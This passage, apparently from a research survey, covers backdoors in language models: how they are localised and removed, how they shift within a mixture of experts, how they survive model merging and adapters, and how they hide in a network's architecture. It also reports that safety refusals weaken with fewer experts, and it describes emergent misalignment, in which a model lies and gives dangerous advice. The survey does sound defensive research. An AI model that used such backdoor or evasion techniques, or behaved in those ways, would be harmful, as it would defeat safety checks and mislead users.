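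A backdoor may therefore consist of a small new trigger detector connected to large existing circuits that produce the behaviour. In the refund shop, the model would have to learn to recognise "lavender umbrella", but it could already approve refunds. A search for the smallest set of neurons to remove would tend to find the detector, while a search for heads that influence the output language would tend to find the existing circuits. The residual-stream features that stopped the French trigger fit this account. Training masks on a Gaperon model would test it more directly, especially if the researchers checked whether the model could still write ordinary French afterwards.

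The answer also depends on the unit measured. Each head in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model outputs 128 numbers, so a trigger and a language could share a head but use different directions within it, like the modular subspaces in the previous section. Lasnier and colleagues measured similar outputs for the two, which suggests that the directions overlap at least partly. When Yu and colleagues masked whole heads instead of neurons, they had to remove 3.6% of the heads, and the refusal backdoor still succeeded on 14% of new inputs.

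Masks also identify small circuits partly because researchers train them to. The objective in Yu and colleagues' experiments penalised every neuron in the backdoor circuit and every neuron removed from the clean part. With so many neurons and only 100 training examples, many different masks might work about equally well. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in Wang and Veitch's example, edits at random places worked as well as retraining. A better test would train several masks from different starting points and check whether the same neurons appear in each.

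A mask can appear to remove a backdoor by badly damaging the whole model. When trained without the technique that keeps the switches strictly on or off, the mask removed only 0.10% of neurons and brought attack success to zero. But the model's maths score also fell to zero, and its general knowledge score fell to 25.9%, about the level of guessing on four-option questions.

Yu and colleagues found a small circuit for ordinary safety training too. Removing 3.0% of Llama's attention heads and 0.8% of its feed-forward neurons raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept about 92% of its general ability. Normal behaviour can therefore also depend on a small set of critical neurons, so finding such a set does not by itself show that a model has a backdoor.

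### Critical layers can move

Even an accurate map of a backdoor may go out of date when someone trains the model further. *Backdoor Collapse* describes a defence for people who don't know the backdoor's trigger. The defenders add two backdoors that produce the same harmless reply, then train the model to answer normally when it sees the triggers for those two. The unknown backdoor usually disappears along with the added ones.

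The researchers checked which layers the original backdoor depended on before and after they added their own. In one model, they switched off attention heads one at a time and averaged the drop in attack success rate across each layer's heads.

| Layer | Fall before adding new backdoors | Fall after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 93% |
| 5 | 97% | 22% |
| 6 | 22% | 85% |
| 7 | 19% | 96% |
| 11 | 97% | 20% |

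After the extra training, the backdoor was no longer in layers 5 and 11, so an inspector who had found it there would have been looking in the wrong place. In another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the critical layer moved from layer 18 to layer 4.

The comparison is complicated because the new training also changed the old trigger's effect. The model often responded to it with the defenders' harmless reply instead of the attacker's output. The old mechanism may have moved, or the old trigger may now activate the new one. In either case, a record of which layers matter is reliable only for the exact version of the model tested.

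If switching off almost any head in layer 5 stops the backdoor, then the backdoor depends on nearly all of those heads and is spread across the layer, so the averages in the table also don't mean that one head contains it.

### Localised, isolated or removable?

Some parts of these backdoors' mechanisms are more localised than others. Many heads together recognise the French trigger, but its signal stays at one token position for most of its path through the network, and the last feed-forward layer does most of the conversion into French. In the backdoors that researchers added by fine-tuning, a small set of neurons is often critical, though the evidence doesn't establish that this set is unique or contains the whole mechanism. Inspectors therefore can't yet choose one part of a model to check closely and skim the rest.

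None of the backdoors was isolated, since each one controlled the model's final output. The French trigger's signal enters the shared residual stream within the first quarter of the network, and later layers carry it to the end. The backdoors may also affect how the model handles inputs without a trigger. Qwen's score on maths problems fell from 90.0% to 80.3% after the refusal backdoor was added, and removing the critical neurons raised it only to 86.3%. But fine-tuning on a narrow dataset could have caused that loss without any backdoor, and Yu and colleagues didn't separate the two causes.

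The evidence is strongest that backdoors can be removed. People who know the trigger can often cut the attack's success rate to a few percent with little loss of the model's ability, and they may not need to know where the backdoor sits. When Yu and colleagues retrained only the refusal circuit they had found, attack success fell to zero, but ordinary LoRA fine-tuning of the model did equally well. The defence in *Backdoor Collapse* requires knowing neither the trigger nor the backdoor's location. It lowered attack success to 4.4% on average across three models, while ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left it at 90% in Llama 3. Attacks still succeeded 23% of the time against this defence when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words.

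## Does splitting a network into experts confine attacks and backdoors?

A mixture of experts seems better able to contain a fault than the dense language models of the previous section, in which every neuron can respond to every token. The router sends each token to only a few experts in a layer, and an expert that receives no tokens can't affect the answer. But this protection depends on which experts the router picks, and changing the input can change that choice.

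### The gain of a mixture of experts

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, worked out how much a mixture can magnify a small change in its input. For an input x, the output is

f(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) fᵢ(x),

where fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and pᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. The router has a vector sᵢ for each expert and scores the expert by the dot product of sᵢ and x. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

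The gain of the whole mixture is at most

max Lᵢ + sup ‖Σ pᵢ(x) fᵢ(x) (sᵢ − s̄(x))‖,

where Lᵢ is the gain of expert i, s̄(x) is the weighted average of the router vectors, and "sup" means the largest value over all inputs. The part before the plus sign covers changes in the experts' outputs, and the part after it, the router term, covers changes in their weights.

With two experts whose outputs are single numbers, the router term for a given input simplifies to

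p₁p₂ × |f₁ − f₂| × ‖s₁ − s₂‖.

The product p₁p₂ is largest at the routing boundary, where both weights are ½ and the product is ¼. Suppose the experts' outputs differ by 2 there and the router vectors are a distance of 4 apart. The router term is then ¼ × 2 × 4 = 2. If each expert has a gain of 1, the bound for the mixture is 3, three times what it would be without the router term. If the experts' outputs differ by only 0.1, the router term is 0.1 and the bound is 1.1.

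The danger is greatest near the boundary. In the same example, the router gives one expert about 98% of the weight for an input at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The router term is then only about 0.14, even if the experts still differ by 2.

Most large models use sparse mixtures, which run only the few experts with the highest scores. If a model uses only the top expert, it switches experts when an input crosses the boundary. An arbitrarily small change to the input can then move the output by the full difference of 2, so the mixture has no finite gain. Puigcerver and colleagues analysed the smooth version for this reason.

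The formula suggests that specialisation conflicts with robustness. Experts that do very different things are better modules, but they make the boundary between them more dangerous. If the experts agree at the boundary, it is safe, but only because the router's choice hardly matters there.

### When experts lower the gain

Splitting a model can also make it less sensitive to changes in its input. Puigcerver and colleagues proved this for linear experts with fixed routing, when the data falls into groups at right angles to each other, each with its own expert. A dense linear model has to handle all the groups, so its weight vector is the sum of the experts' weight vectors. With 16 experts that each have a gain of 1, this sum has a length of √16, so the dense model has a gain of 4. In general, splitting the model into E equally strong experts lowers the gain by a factor of √E.

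The advantage shrinks as the groups overlap more, and it can reverse. Fixed routing removes the router term from the calculation, so the proof doesn't cover attacks that change which expert is chosen.

In *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) found that mixtures had a similar advantage against random noise over dense models with the same total number of parameters. In their model, each input carries useful information in one block of features, while noise affects every block. Suppose there are ten equally common blocks, the useful signal has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.1. The best dense linear model reads all ten blocks, nine of which contain only noise, so it has to shrink its weights to 50% of their true values to limit the damage. An expert that reads only the right block has to shrink them only to 91%.

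Sun and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity and found that mixtures coped better with noise. But their theory assumes modular data and nearly perfect routing, and an adversary would try to disrupt the routing.

### What happens under attack?

Puigcerver and colleagues tested an ordinary vision transformer against a mixture-of-experts version, which had 32 experts in every other feed-forward layer and used two of them for each image patch. The ordinary model misclassified 19.3% of clean ImageNet photographs and the mixture-of-experts model 17.8%. The mixture-of-experts model also made fewer errors on adversarially perturbed images across a wide range of attack strengths, both before and after training on such images.

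The paper describes the two models as requiring equal computation, which is roughly true. The ordinary model used 8.9 billion operations per image and the mixture used 12.4 billion, but a dense model needed 17.9 billion to match the mixture's accuracy.

The attacks often changed the routing. The researchers compared the sets of experts chosen for each patch before and after the attack, scoring identical sets 0 and sets with no experts in common 1. A stronger attack raised the score for an early layer from about 0.2 to about 0.5. If one of a patch's two experts changes, the patch scores 0.67, so a layer score of 0.5 could mean that three quarters of the patches had one expert replaced.

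The mixture still kept its advantage, probably because experts on either side of a routing boundary gave similar outputs. After the final training on ImageNet, all mixtures with more than two experts were about equally robust. The mixture's robustness therefore seems to come from redundancy among its experts rather than from isolation between them.

In a later paper, *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built image classifiers with four experts. They designed perturbations to disrupt the experts, the router or the whole model, then applied each one to the complete model. The table shows the percentage of small photographs that the model still classified correctly.

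| Training method | No attack | Attack aimed at experts | Attack aimed at router | Attack aimed at whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 3.1 | 54.7 | 52.5 |
| On attacked images | 79.1 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 53.7 |
| On attacked images, with a strengthened backup expert | 77.8 | 75.7 | 72.3 | 69.1 |

With ordinary training, the experts were much more fragile than the router. The test in the first row also overstated the whole model's robustness. An attack on the whole model could in principle have used the perturbations that fooled the experts, so the model's true worst case was at most 3.1%, not 52.5%. Puigcerver and colleagues' results might have a similar problem, although the stronger attack they tried did not change their conclusion.

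The second row matters more for modularity. After training on attacked images, the model seemed fairly robust to attacks on either the experts or the router, but an attack on both reduced its accuracy to 53.7%. Testing the two parts separately would have missed this weakness. Zhang and colleagues explain that the router could send an attacked input to an expert that the training had left weak.

The remedy was to train the expert with the second-highest router weight to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images. This raised accuracy under the combined attack to 69.1%, because the input now went to a more robust expert when the routing changed.

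*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) addresses a related problem that arises when experts specialise in different attacks. An expert trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel may be weak against larger changes to a few pixels, and an attacker who steers the router towards the wrong specialist can compromise the whole model. The method therefore excludes specialists whose worst-case performance is poor, which again makes the experts less specialised. On two image datasets, the complete method improved accuracy against all the tested attack types together by 2.37 and 2.13 percentage points over the best earlier method.

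### Measuring the stability of a router

Another approach is to make the router harder to disturb. An ordinary router's scores grow with the length of a token's vector, so an unusually long vector can distort the competition between experts. *L2R* (Yang, Togo and colleagues, 2026) limits how much length can affect the score. Models trained with this router performed better overall on language and image tasks. But the limit applies only to the vector's length, so an attacker could still try to change its direction enough to send the token to a different expert.

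Some measures of stability can miss routing changes. *FaceMoE* (2026) describes a face recognition model with three experts and reports that its routing is stable because each expert still handled between 32.6% and 34.6% of the tokens under three different attacks. But those shares would barely change if all of expert 1's tokens moved to expert 2, all of expert 2's to expert 3, and all of expert 3's to expert 1. To show that routing is stable, researchers need to compare which expert each token goes to with and without the attack, as Puigcerver and colleagues did.

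### When users share an expert

A fault can also spread between users who never exchange data. Companies usually process several users' requests together in a batch to use their hardware more efficiently. Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens from a batch each expert can accept. When an expert is full, the remaining tokens skip it or go to another expert. Users therefore share each expert's capacity without a safeguard between them, and one user's text can affect how the model handles another's.

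In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) demonstrated the problem on Mixtral, an open model that has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. The victim's request asked for the answer to 1 + 1, and the attacker controlled the other seven requests in the batch. The model's most likely answer changed from "2" to "1" once the attacker's tokens had filled an expert that the victim's request needed.

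Hayes and colleagues call this a toy experiment. Mixtral has no capacity limit by default and is not vulnerable, so they added a limit of 38 tokens per expert for a batch of 96. The attack failed when an expert could accept at least half the batch or when the victim's request came first. The attacker also needed to see the model's output probabilities and share a batch with the victim, which would be hard to arrange on a commercial service.

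The only complete fix is to remove the limit or make it large enough for the entire batch, which can waste memory and computation. Shuffling the requests, allowing more spare capacity and choosing experts partly at random each stopped this attack, but they may not stop a better one.

*BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which the same weakness exposed a user's private input, so the consequences may go beyond wrong answers. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) describes new methods that save computation by sending tokens to experts already in use for other requests in the batch. With these methods, the computation for one request depends on the others even if no expert has a capacity limit.

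### Backdoors in a few experts

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor in a few experts can control a whole language model. They altered two experts in one layer of each of Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE, along with some attention weights, and left the router unchanged. One backdoor, designed to make the model insult the user when the trigger appeared, succeeded on an average of 98% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the model. On 2,464 ordinary inputs, two models never produced the insult and the third produced it once.

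Part of the mechanism was clearly localised in the two experts. Switching them off on triggered inputs, or restoring their original weights, reduced successful attacks from at least 196 out of 200 to zero in all three models. Doing the same to two other experts made no difference. But sending ordinary inputs through the two experts never produced the insult, so they could not cause the behaviour alone.

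The backdoor's effect was not confined to the two experts. Their small contribution to one layer was enough for the backdoor to control the answer. In OLMoE, the trigger raised the two experts' share of their layer's expert output from 0.5% to 4.2%, averaged over the whole prompt. In DeepSeek-MoE, the share rose from 0.8% to 3.3%.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, report attack success rates of 90% to 100% on classification tasks and 53% to 100% on text generation in three mixture-of-experts models, one of which was also DeepSeek-MoE. Accuracy on clean inputs held up in some cases but fell in others, for example from 89% to 75% when one model sorted news stories. Their method sends triggered inputs only to chosen experts, so it needs some control over routing. When Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version without this control, its average success rate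 never exceeded 16%. A tamper-proof router might therefore stop some backdoors, but it would not have stopped the ones Wang and colleagues planted, which worked with the original router.

### Safety training in a few experts

Useful behaviour can also be concentrated in a few experts, and losing them can then harm the whole model. For example, companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Operators sometimes make a mixture faster and cheaper to run by using fewer experts per token than it used in training, and Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that this can weaken the refusal training. Operators usually check that the model still answers general questions correctly, but not that it still refuses harmful requests.

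The researchers tested nine models with about two thirds of the usual number of experts per token, using prompts that asked for harmful help and told the model not to refuse. Three of the models answered a significantly larger share of the harmful requests, with increases of 18.4, 9.5 and 6.6 percentage points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points. Two of the other models became safer.

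The operator's setting drops the experts with the lowest router scores for each token, regardless of their role in refusals. The damage occurred mostly while the model processed the request and wrote the first few words of its answer. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so an answer that starts by agreeing to help tends to continue that way.

This also suggests a repair with little loss of speed. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used the normal number of experts for the request and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switched to the smaller number. With the same kind of prompt, this kept the change in harmful answers between −2.1 and +1.3 points in the three affected models and preserved at least 85% of the speed gain when the system handled 8 or 32 requests at once.

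*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same weakness but considers deliberate attacks. If safe behaviour depends on which experts the router selects, an attacker can try to bypass those experts, retrain them or disable some of their neurons. Many recent mixture-of-experts models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. Meng and colleagues found neurons important for safety in these too, at 63% to 89% of the density in ordinary experts.

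Training small adapters on the shared experts to strengthen refusals reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 60%. It changed at most 0.25% of the model's parameters and lowered average scores on five ability tests by at most 1.4%. Combining the adapters with a defence for the router reduced the attack success rate to 4.8%, less than a fifth of the rate with the router defence alone.

This defence makes the model safer by making one safety mechanism less modular. Every token now passes through that mechanism, so an attacker can't avoid it by changing how tokens are routed. But a fault in a shared expert can also affect every token, which makes shared experts an attractive place for a backdoor.

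### Is a concentrated fault easier to find and repair?

Concentrating a backdoor in two experts could help defenders, because two bad experts should be easier to find and replace than a backdoor spread over a whole network. Wang and colleagues' results support this when the defender has a trustworthy copy of the model from before the tampering. In an audit of Mixtral, they ranked the experts by how much their weights had changed, and the two altered experts ranked highest every time.

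But the audit could not show that the changes were malicious, because harmless training on the same task changed the experts' weights by about as much as the backdoor did. Checking the size of the experts' outputs worked better, flagging the backdoored model on 55% of test inputs and a harmlessly trained one on 1%. That might justify a closer look at a downloaded model, but checks meant to identify individual inputs containing the trigger did little better than chance.

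A defender without a trustworthy copy could guess that the backdoor is in experts that the model seldom uses. Wang and colleagues tested two defenses based on this guess, neither of which required knowing the trigger. One removed the seldom-used experts from every layer, and the other kept them but sent tokens to other experts. The table shows the results for the insult backdoor. Helpfulness is scored from 1 to 10, and the last column is accuracy on an unrelated task, sorting products into categories.

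| Model and repair | Attack success | Helpfulness | Product sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, no repair | 100% | 5.89 | 74.8% |
| Mixtral, experts removed | 0% | 3.27 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral, tokens sent elsewhere | 18% | 5.30 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE, no repair | 100% | 5.43 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE, experts removed | 0% | 2.93 | 24.0% |
| OLMoE, tokens sent elsewhere | 0.5% | 4.47 | 47.0% |

Removing the experts stopped the backdoor but badly damaged the model. Sending tokens to other experts worked better, especially in OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, compared with eight in Mixtral, and can more easily work without a few of them.

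The repair has a drawback, because an expert that is little used on one task may be essential for another. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the two altered experts in OLMoE each handled less than 10% of the tokens in general instructions. When the model summarised conversations, the same two were the most used in their layer, handling 72% and 55% of the tokens.

Disagreement between experts raises the gain at a routing boundary, but it could also help to reveal an attack if at least one expert is unaffected. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) describes a defence for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network. Its experts tend to disagree more about nodes that an attacker has tampered with, because only some experts rely on the features that the attacker changed. The defence trains the router to rely less on the majority in such cases and to take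 the dissenting experts' outputs into account.

Sparse routing may even make a backdoor harder to remove. Wang and colleagues retrained their backdoored Mixtral three times on 4,000 clean examples, and the attack still succeeded 92.5% of the time. They suggest that clean retraining makes fewer corrections to experts that seldom receive ordinary inputs.

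## Is a model assembled from separately checked modules safe?

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are trained together, but people also assemble models from parts that strangers trained separately. Someone who wants a medical chatbot with a friendly style can download one adapter for medicine and another for style, then add both to a base model. Even if each adapter passed its developer's tests, the combination may behave in ways that neither developer saw.

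### Combining models by adding weights

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job, shifts a model's weights away from those of its base model. If θ₀ is the list of base weights and θᵢ is the list after fine-tuning for task i, researchers call the difference τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ a task vector. Model merging adds several task vectors to the same base:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each coefficient λ sets how much of a task vector to include. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in a medical model and 0.46 in a style model. The changes from the base are +0.10 and −0.04. A plain average uses λ = ½ for both and gives 0.53, while another common setting, λ = 0.3, gives 0.518. Merging repeats this calculation for every weight. It needs no training data, but the models must have the same architecture and normally the same base.

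An adapter is a compressed task vector, because the product of its two thin matrices, BA, is a change to the base weights. Applying two adapters to the same layer changes its weights from W to W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂, and every later layer is affected by their combined contribution.

Adapters are popular because they are small. An adapter for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*). Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *LoRATK* that by May 2025, people had shared more than 1,900 adapters for that model on the website Hugging Face. They point out that few people would download a complete model from a stranger when well-known companies offer tested ones. But people have a reason to try a stranger's adapter, since it may provide a skill or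 a fictional character that no company offers.

### Does a backdoor survive the mixing?

Merging should weaken an ordinary backdoor, because the merging coefficient λ scales down the attacker's task vector. Suppose an image classifier's correct class normally leads by 2 points, and a trigger adds 5 points to the attacker's class. If the trigger's effect shrinks in proportion to λ, it adds 2.5 points at λ = 0.5, which is still enough to overcome the lead, but only 1.5 points at λ = 0.3, so the backdoor fails.

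*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found this weakening in real image classifiers. Existing backdoors that worked well in a single model succeeded on fewer than 20% of triggered images after merging. But a backdoor designed to survive merging succeeded on more than 90%, even though the attacker supplied only one of the merged models.

The backdoor could also affect tasks that came from other contributors. In one example, the attacker supplies a model that recognises everyday objects, and someone else supplies the model for traffic signs. When the trigger is present, the merged model mistakes a speed limit sign for a stop sign.

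*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger dilution by merging one backdoored model with nine clean models for the same task, at λ = 0.1. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell to between 0.2% and 0.3% on two image datasets. The *BadMerging* backdoor still succeeded 27.3% of the time on one dataset and 84.0% on the other, and a strengthened version reached 97.2% and 99.99%, respectively.

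Pawlak and colleagues trace the difference to the base model. An ordinary trigger has no special effect on the base, so the backdoor exists only in the attacker's contribution and weakens along with it. The more durable triggers exploit existing weaknesses in the base model, much as an adversarial perturbation does, and they had an effect even when every merged model was clean. Every contributor who starts from that base inherits those weaknesses, so this is a common-cause failure, and removing the attacker's model would not completely fix it.

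Backdoors in language model adapters can survive merging too. In *LoRATK*, researchers merged backdoored adapters with useful ones for Llama 3.1 8B. The backdoors made the model answer harmful requests, respond negatively or refuse to help. They succeeded 55.3% of the time on average after plain merging with adapters for commonsense reasoning. A variant designed to survive merging succeeded 95.8% of the time.

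The merged adapters remained useful, so people would have a reason to keep them. With the more durable backdoor, the model scored 84.8% on commonsense reasoning, compared with 87.5% with a clean adapter and 70.4% with no adapter. The score fell more on a programming test, from 43.7% to 34.9%.

The 55.3% average also covers a wide range of results. A backdoor's average success after plain merging ranged from 34% to 97%, depending on which parts of the base model the adapters changed. A tester who saw a backdoor weaken in one combination therefore could not assume that it would weaken in another.

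Backdoors in adapters may be easier to remove than to dilute. In one test in *LoRATK*, deleting the feed-forward part of a backdoored adapter reduced attack success from 100% to zero. In the 2024 study, the same deletion was tested on a maths adapter whose backdoor inserted the word "Amazon" into answers about OpenAI. It reduced attack success from 92.5% to 35% without lowering the adapter's maths score. This repair doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it could ruin an adapter that keeps its useful skill in the same part. Most adapters shared for Llama 3.1 8B included a feed-forward part.

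Some people use several adapters at once without merging them permanently, especially to generate images. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LoRA Betrays* with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns text into pictures. With one of their adapters, "a photo of a car" produced a car, but "a photo of a cool car" produced a cat, a dog or a plane. Other adapters imitated an artistic style but produced violent or otherwise disturbing pictures when the prompt contained a trigger. The table shows the results of using up to four backdoored adapters at once. The match score measures how well pictures fit ordinary prompts, and higher is better.

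| Number of adapters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object backdoor: attack success | 99.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 91.6% |
| Object backdoor: match score | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 27.3 |
| Style backdoor: attack success | 81.4% | 77.2% | 68.7% | 65.5% |
| Style backdoor: match score | 30.6 | 27.3 | 25.9 | 23.4 |

Stacking the adapters weakened their backdoors but also made the ordinary pictures worse, so a user would probably give up on the combination before the backdoors stopped working. Because all the stacked adapters had backdoors, the experiment measures how much backdoors interfere with each other, not how well three clean adapters would dilute a single bad one.

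### Is it enough to check every part?

If combining parts doesn't reliably remove backdoors, a company has to find them beforehand. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads the trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights, so *LoRATK* now looks too pessimistic in stating that nobody can directly inspect an adapter's weights for a backdoor. The method's first guess was exactly right in all 14 runs with ordinary backdoors, including on architectures that the researchers had not used to develop it. It was less reliable when they adapted the backdoor to make it harder to detect. In one family of small language models, it missed the same two models under four different disguises.

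Lyu and colleagues suggest another check for image adapters. The inspector measures the similarity the model assigns to two phrases, such as "car" and "cool car", before and after adding the adapter. In their tests, a harmless adapter hardly changed the similarity, while a backdoored one made it fall sharply. The inspector has to try the right phrase to find the backdoor, so they recommend starting with common words related to what the adapter is supposed to draw.

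Even a perfect check of each part would miss harm that appears only in the combination. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, showed that pairs of altered language models that refused most harmful requests on their own could answer 72% to 85% of them once merged. A strict check would have rejected the two Llama 2 models, though, because after alteration they answered 26% and 29% of the requests, up from 3% and 8%.

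Two adapters can each pass a safety test and still make a model unsafe when combined. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request whenever its "refusal score" is above zero, and the base model's score is 5. Each adapter lowers the score by 3. With either adapter alone, the score is 2, so the model still refuses and the adapter passes its test. With both, the score is 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, and the model complies.

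Each developer used up part of the base model's safety margin without knowing about the other, and neither needs to have acted maliciously. Averaging the two changes would leave the score at 2 in this example, but averaging doesn't guarantee safety in real networks because their many layers transform inputs nonlinearly.

Testing every pair of adapters wouldn't be enough either. If the score starts at 5 and three adapters each lower it by 2, any two leave it at 1, but all three bring it to −1. Ten adapters allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each combination can use many different coefficients.

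A company doesn't have to test all of these, only the combination and settings it plans to use. Testing those would catch a model that openly answers harmful requests, but not a dormant backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger. The company therefore needs to inspect the parts for hidden triggers and also test the assembled model's behaviour, repeating the behaviour tests whenever it changes an adapter or a coefficient.

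### Breaking a backdoor by mixing models

Dependence between parts can also help the defender. In a backdoored model, an early layer might mark the trigger with a signal that only that model's later layers learned to respond to. If the defender replaces those later layers with ones from another model built on the same base, the signal may have no effect. Ordinary abilities are more likely to survive the swap because both models inherited them from that base.

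Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a defence on this idea in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*. They treat each weight matrix in an attention or feed-forward block as a module. They build a single model by taking the module for each position from one of the available models, rather than having separately trained models vote. A search program chooses which model supplies each module, so that neighbouring modules tend to come from different models.

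The tests used classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive. Before the models were mixed, every backdoor succeeded at least 96% of the time. The table compares module switching with averaging the two models' weights. Where both models had backdoors, the figure is the average of the two backdoors' success rates.

| Models combined | Averaging | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-word trigger and inserted-sentence trigger | 31.9% | 22.0% |
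| Rare-word trigger and synonym trigger | 62.2% | 40.4% |
| Rare-word trigger and sentence-structure trigger | 46.4% | 34.1% |
| Rare-word trigger and a clean model | 39.3% | 12.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 96%. Switching did better than averaging in every row, but some backdoors still worked. The 22.0% average in the first row combines attack success rates of 7.1% for one backdoor and 36.9% for the other. By comparison, a clean classifier gives the attacker's answer on 4.1% of reviews with the rare-word trigger.

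Li and colleagues also prove that, in two-layer networks with no nonlinear steps, switched models are on average at least as far from the two backdoored originals as the averaged model is. This follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose the originals' outputs for some input differ by 3 in one direction because of their first layers, and by 4 at right angles to it because of their second layers. The originals are then 5 apart. The averaged model lies halfway between them, so its distances to the two total 5. A switched model is 4 from one and 3 from the other, for a total of 7.

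That is weaker support than it seems, because a model far from both originals could still contain their backdoors. The proof also omits the term that best fits the intuition. When fine-tuning changes the layers from W₁ and W₂ to W₁ + ΔW₁ and W₂ + ΔW₂, their product contains ΔW₂ΔW₁, which represents the interaction between the two changes. Li and colleagues drop this term because it was small in their simulations. The case for switching therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

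The defence needs at least two models with the same architecture and related tasks, plus 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose the best mixture. It works best when the models' backdoors are unrelated. If someone has uploaded the same backdoored model under two names, switching modules between them changes nothing. Li and colleagues report that switching still beat averaging when separately trained models shared a trigger, presumably because the backdoor worked somewhat differently in each model.

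Another defence is to subtract the backdoor from the model's weights, as Abdelraheem and colleagues did with backdoors they knew. Pawlak and colleagues asked whether subtracting a different backdoor from the attacker's would also help. The defender plants a simple backdoor in their own model, computes the difference between its weights and those of a clean model, and subtracts this difference during merging. This might work if the two backdoors change the weights in similar ways.

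Subtracting a simple backdoor helped only a little. It reduced the *BadMerging* backdoor's success from 84.0% to 65.3% on one dataset and from 27.3% to 16.6% on the other, and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the first dataset, the attack still succeeded about two times in three, so the defense did not contain it, and the strengthened version's success fell only from 99.99% to 99.89%. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or data, but the experiments covered only image models.

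### Backdoors in the wiring

Merging, switching and subtraction change a model's weights, so they can't remove a fault that isn't in the weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in the architecture, the code that defines a network's layers and connections. They added a path from the input image to a late layer. A detector on this path does nothing until the trigger appears, then disrupts the later layers. The detector has no trainable weights, so training can't change it.

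On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the altered network was 80.2% accurate on normal images and 10.0% accurate on images with the trigger, which is no better than guessing. The researchers then erased all the weights and trained the network from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. This completely removed two ordinary backdoors stored in the weights, but the architectural backdoor survived. In the examples they show, the network identified everyone as Will Smith when the trigger was present.

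This backdoor sits in one extra path, and someone who found that path could delete it. But an owner who didn't know about it could retrain the model at great expense and still have the backdoor.

In the original version, the attacker could make the network fail but couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave. The backdoor also needed a direct path from input to output with nothing trainable on it, because training could otherwise cancel its effect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore suggest rejecting any architecture with such a path. That rule may suit simple image classifiers, but it would be hard to apply to transformers, whose residual stream already runs from the first layer to the last. An inspector would instead have to examine what each operation along the stream does.

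People don't seem very good at this kind of inspection. In a study by Langford and colleagues, described in the Alan Turing Institute survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added component. In the same study, an architectural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time after complete retraining on clean data, compared with less than 2% for a backdoor in the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) extends this research to models that handle both pictures and text.

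It isn't clear how common these backdoors are outside laboratories. In their survey, Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner has flagged structures in models on Hugging Face, including one in a file for a simulated football game. They call these structures suspicious rather than confirmed because nobody had publicly shown that any could be triggered.

A company could avoid the extra path by taking the architecture from a source it trusts and loading only the downloaded weights into it. But Childress and colleagues also describe backdoors added later by a compromised compiler, the program that converts a finished model to run on particular hardware. The model's original code then looks clean, so the inspector has to examine the converted file that the company runs.

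## Can training confine unwanted behaviour to a removable part?

A backdoor in a downloaded model could be almost anywhere, because the people inspecting the model had no say in where it went. Developers who train a model themselves can reserve part of the network for knowledge or behaviour they don't want, arrange the training so that it collects there, and delete that part before release. Noise during training can also make a network modular, but it doesn't let anyone choose what each module learns.

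### Narrow training with broad effects

When training does not confine unwanted behaviour, teaching a model one bad habit can change far more than that habit. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

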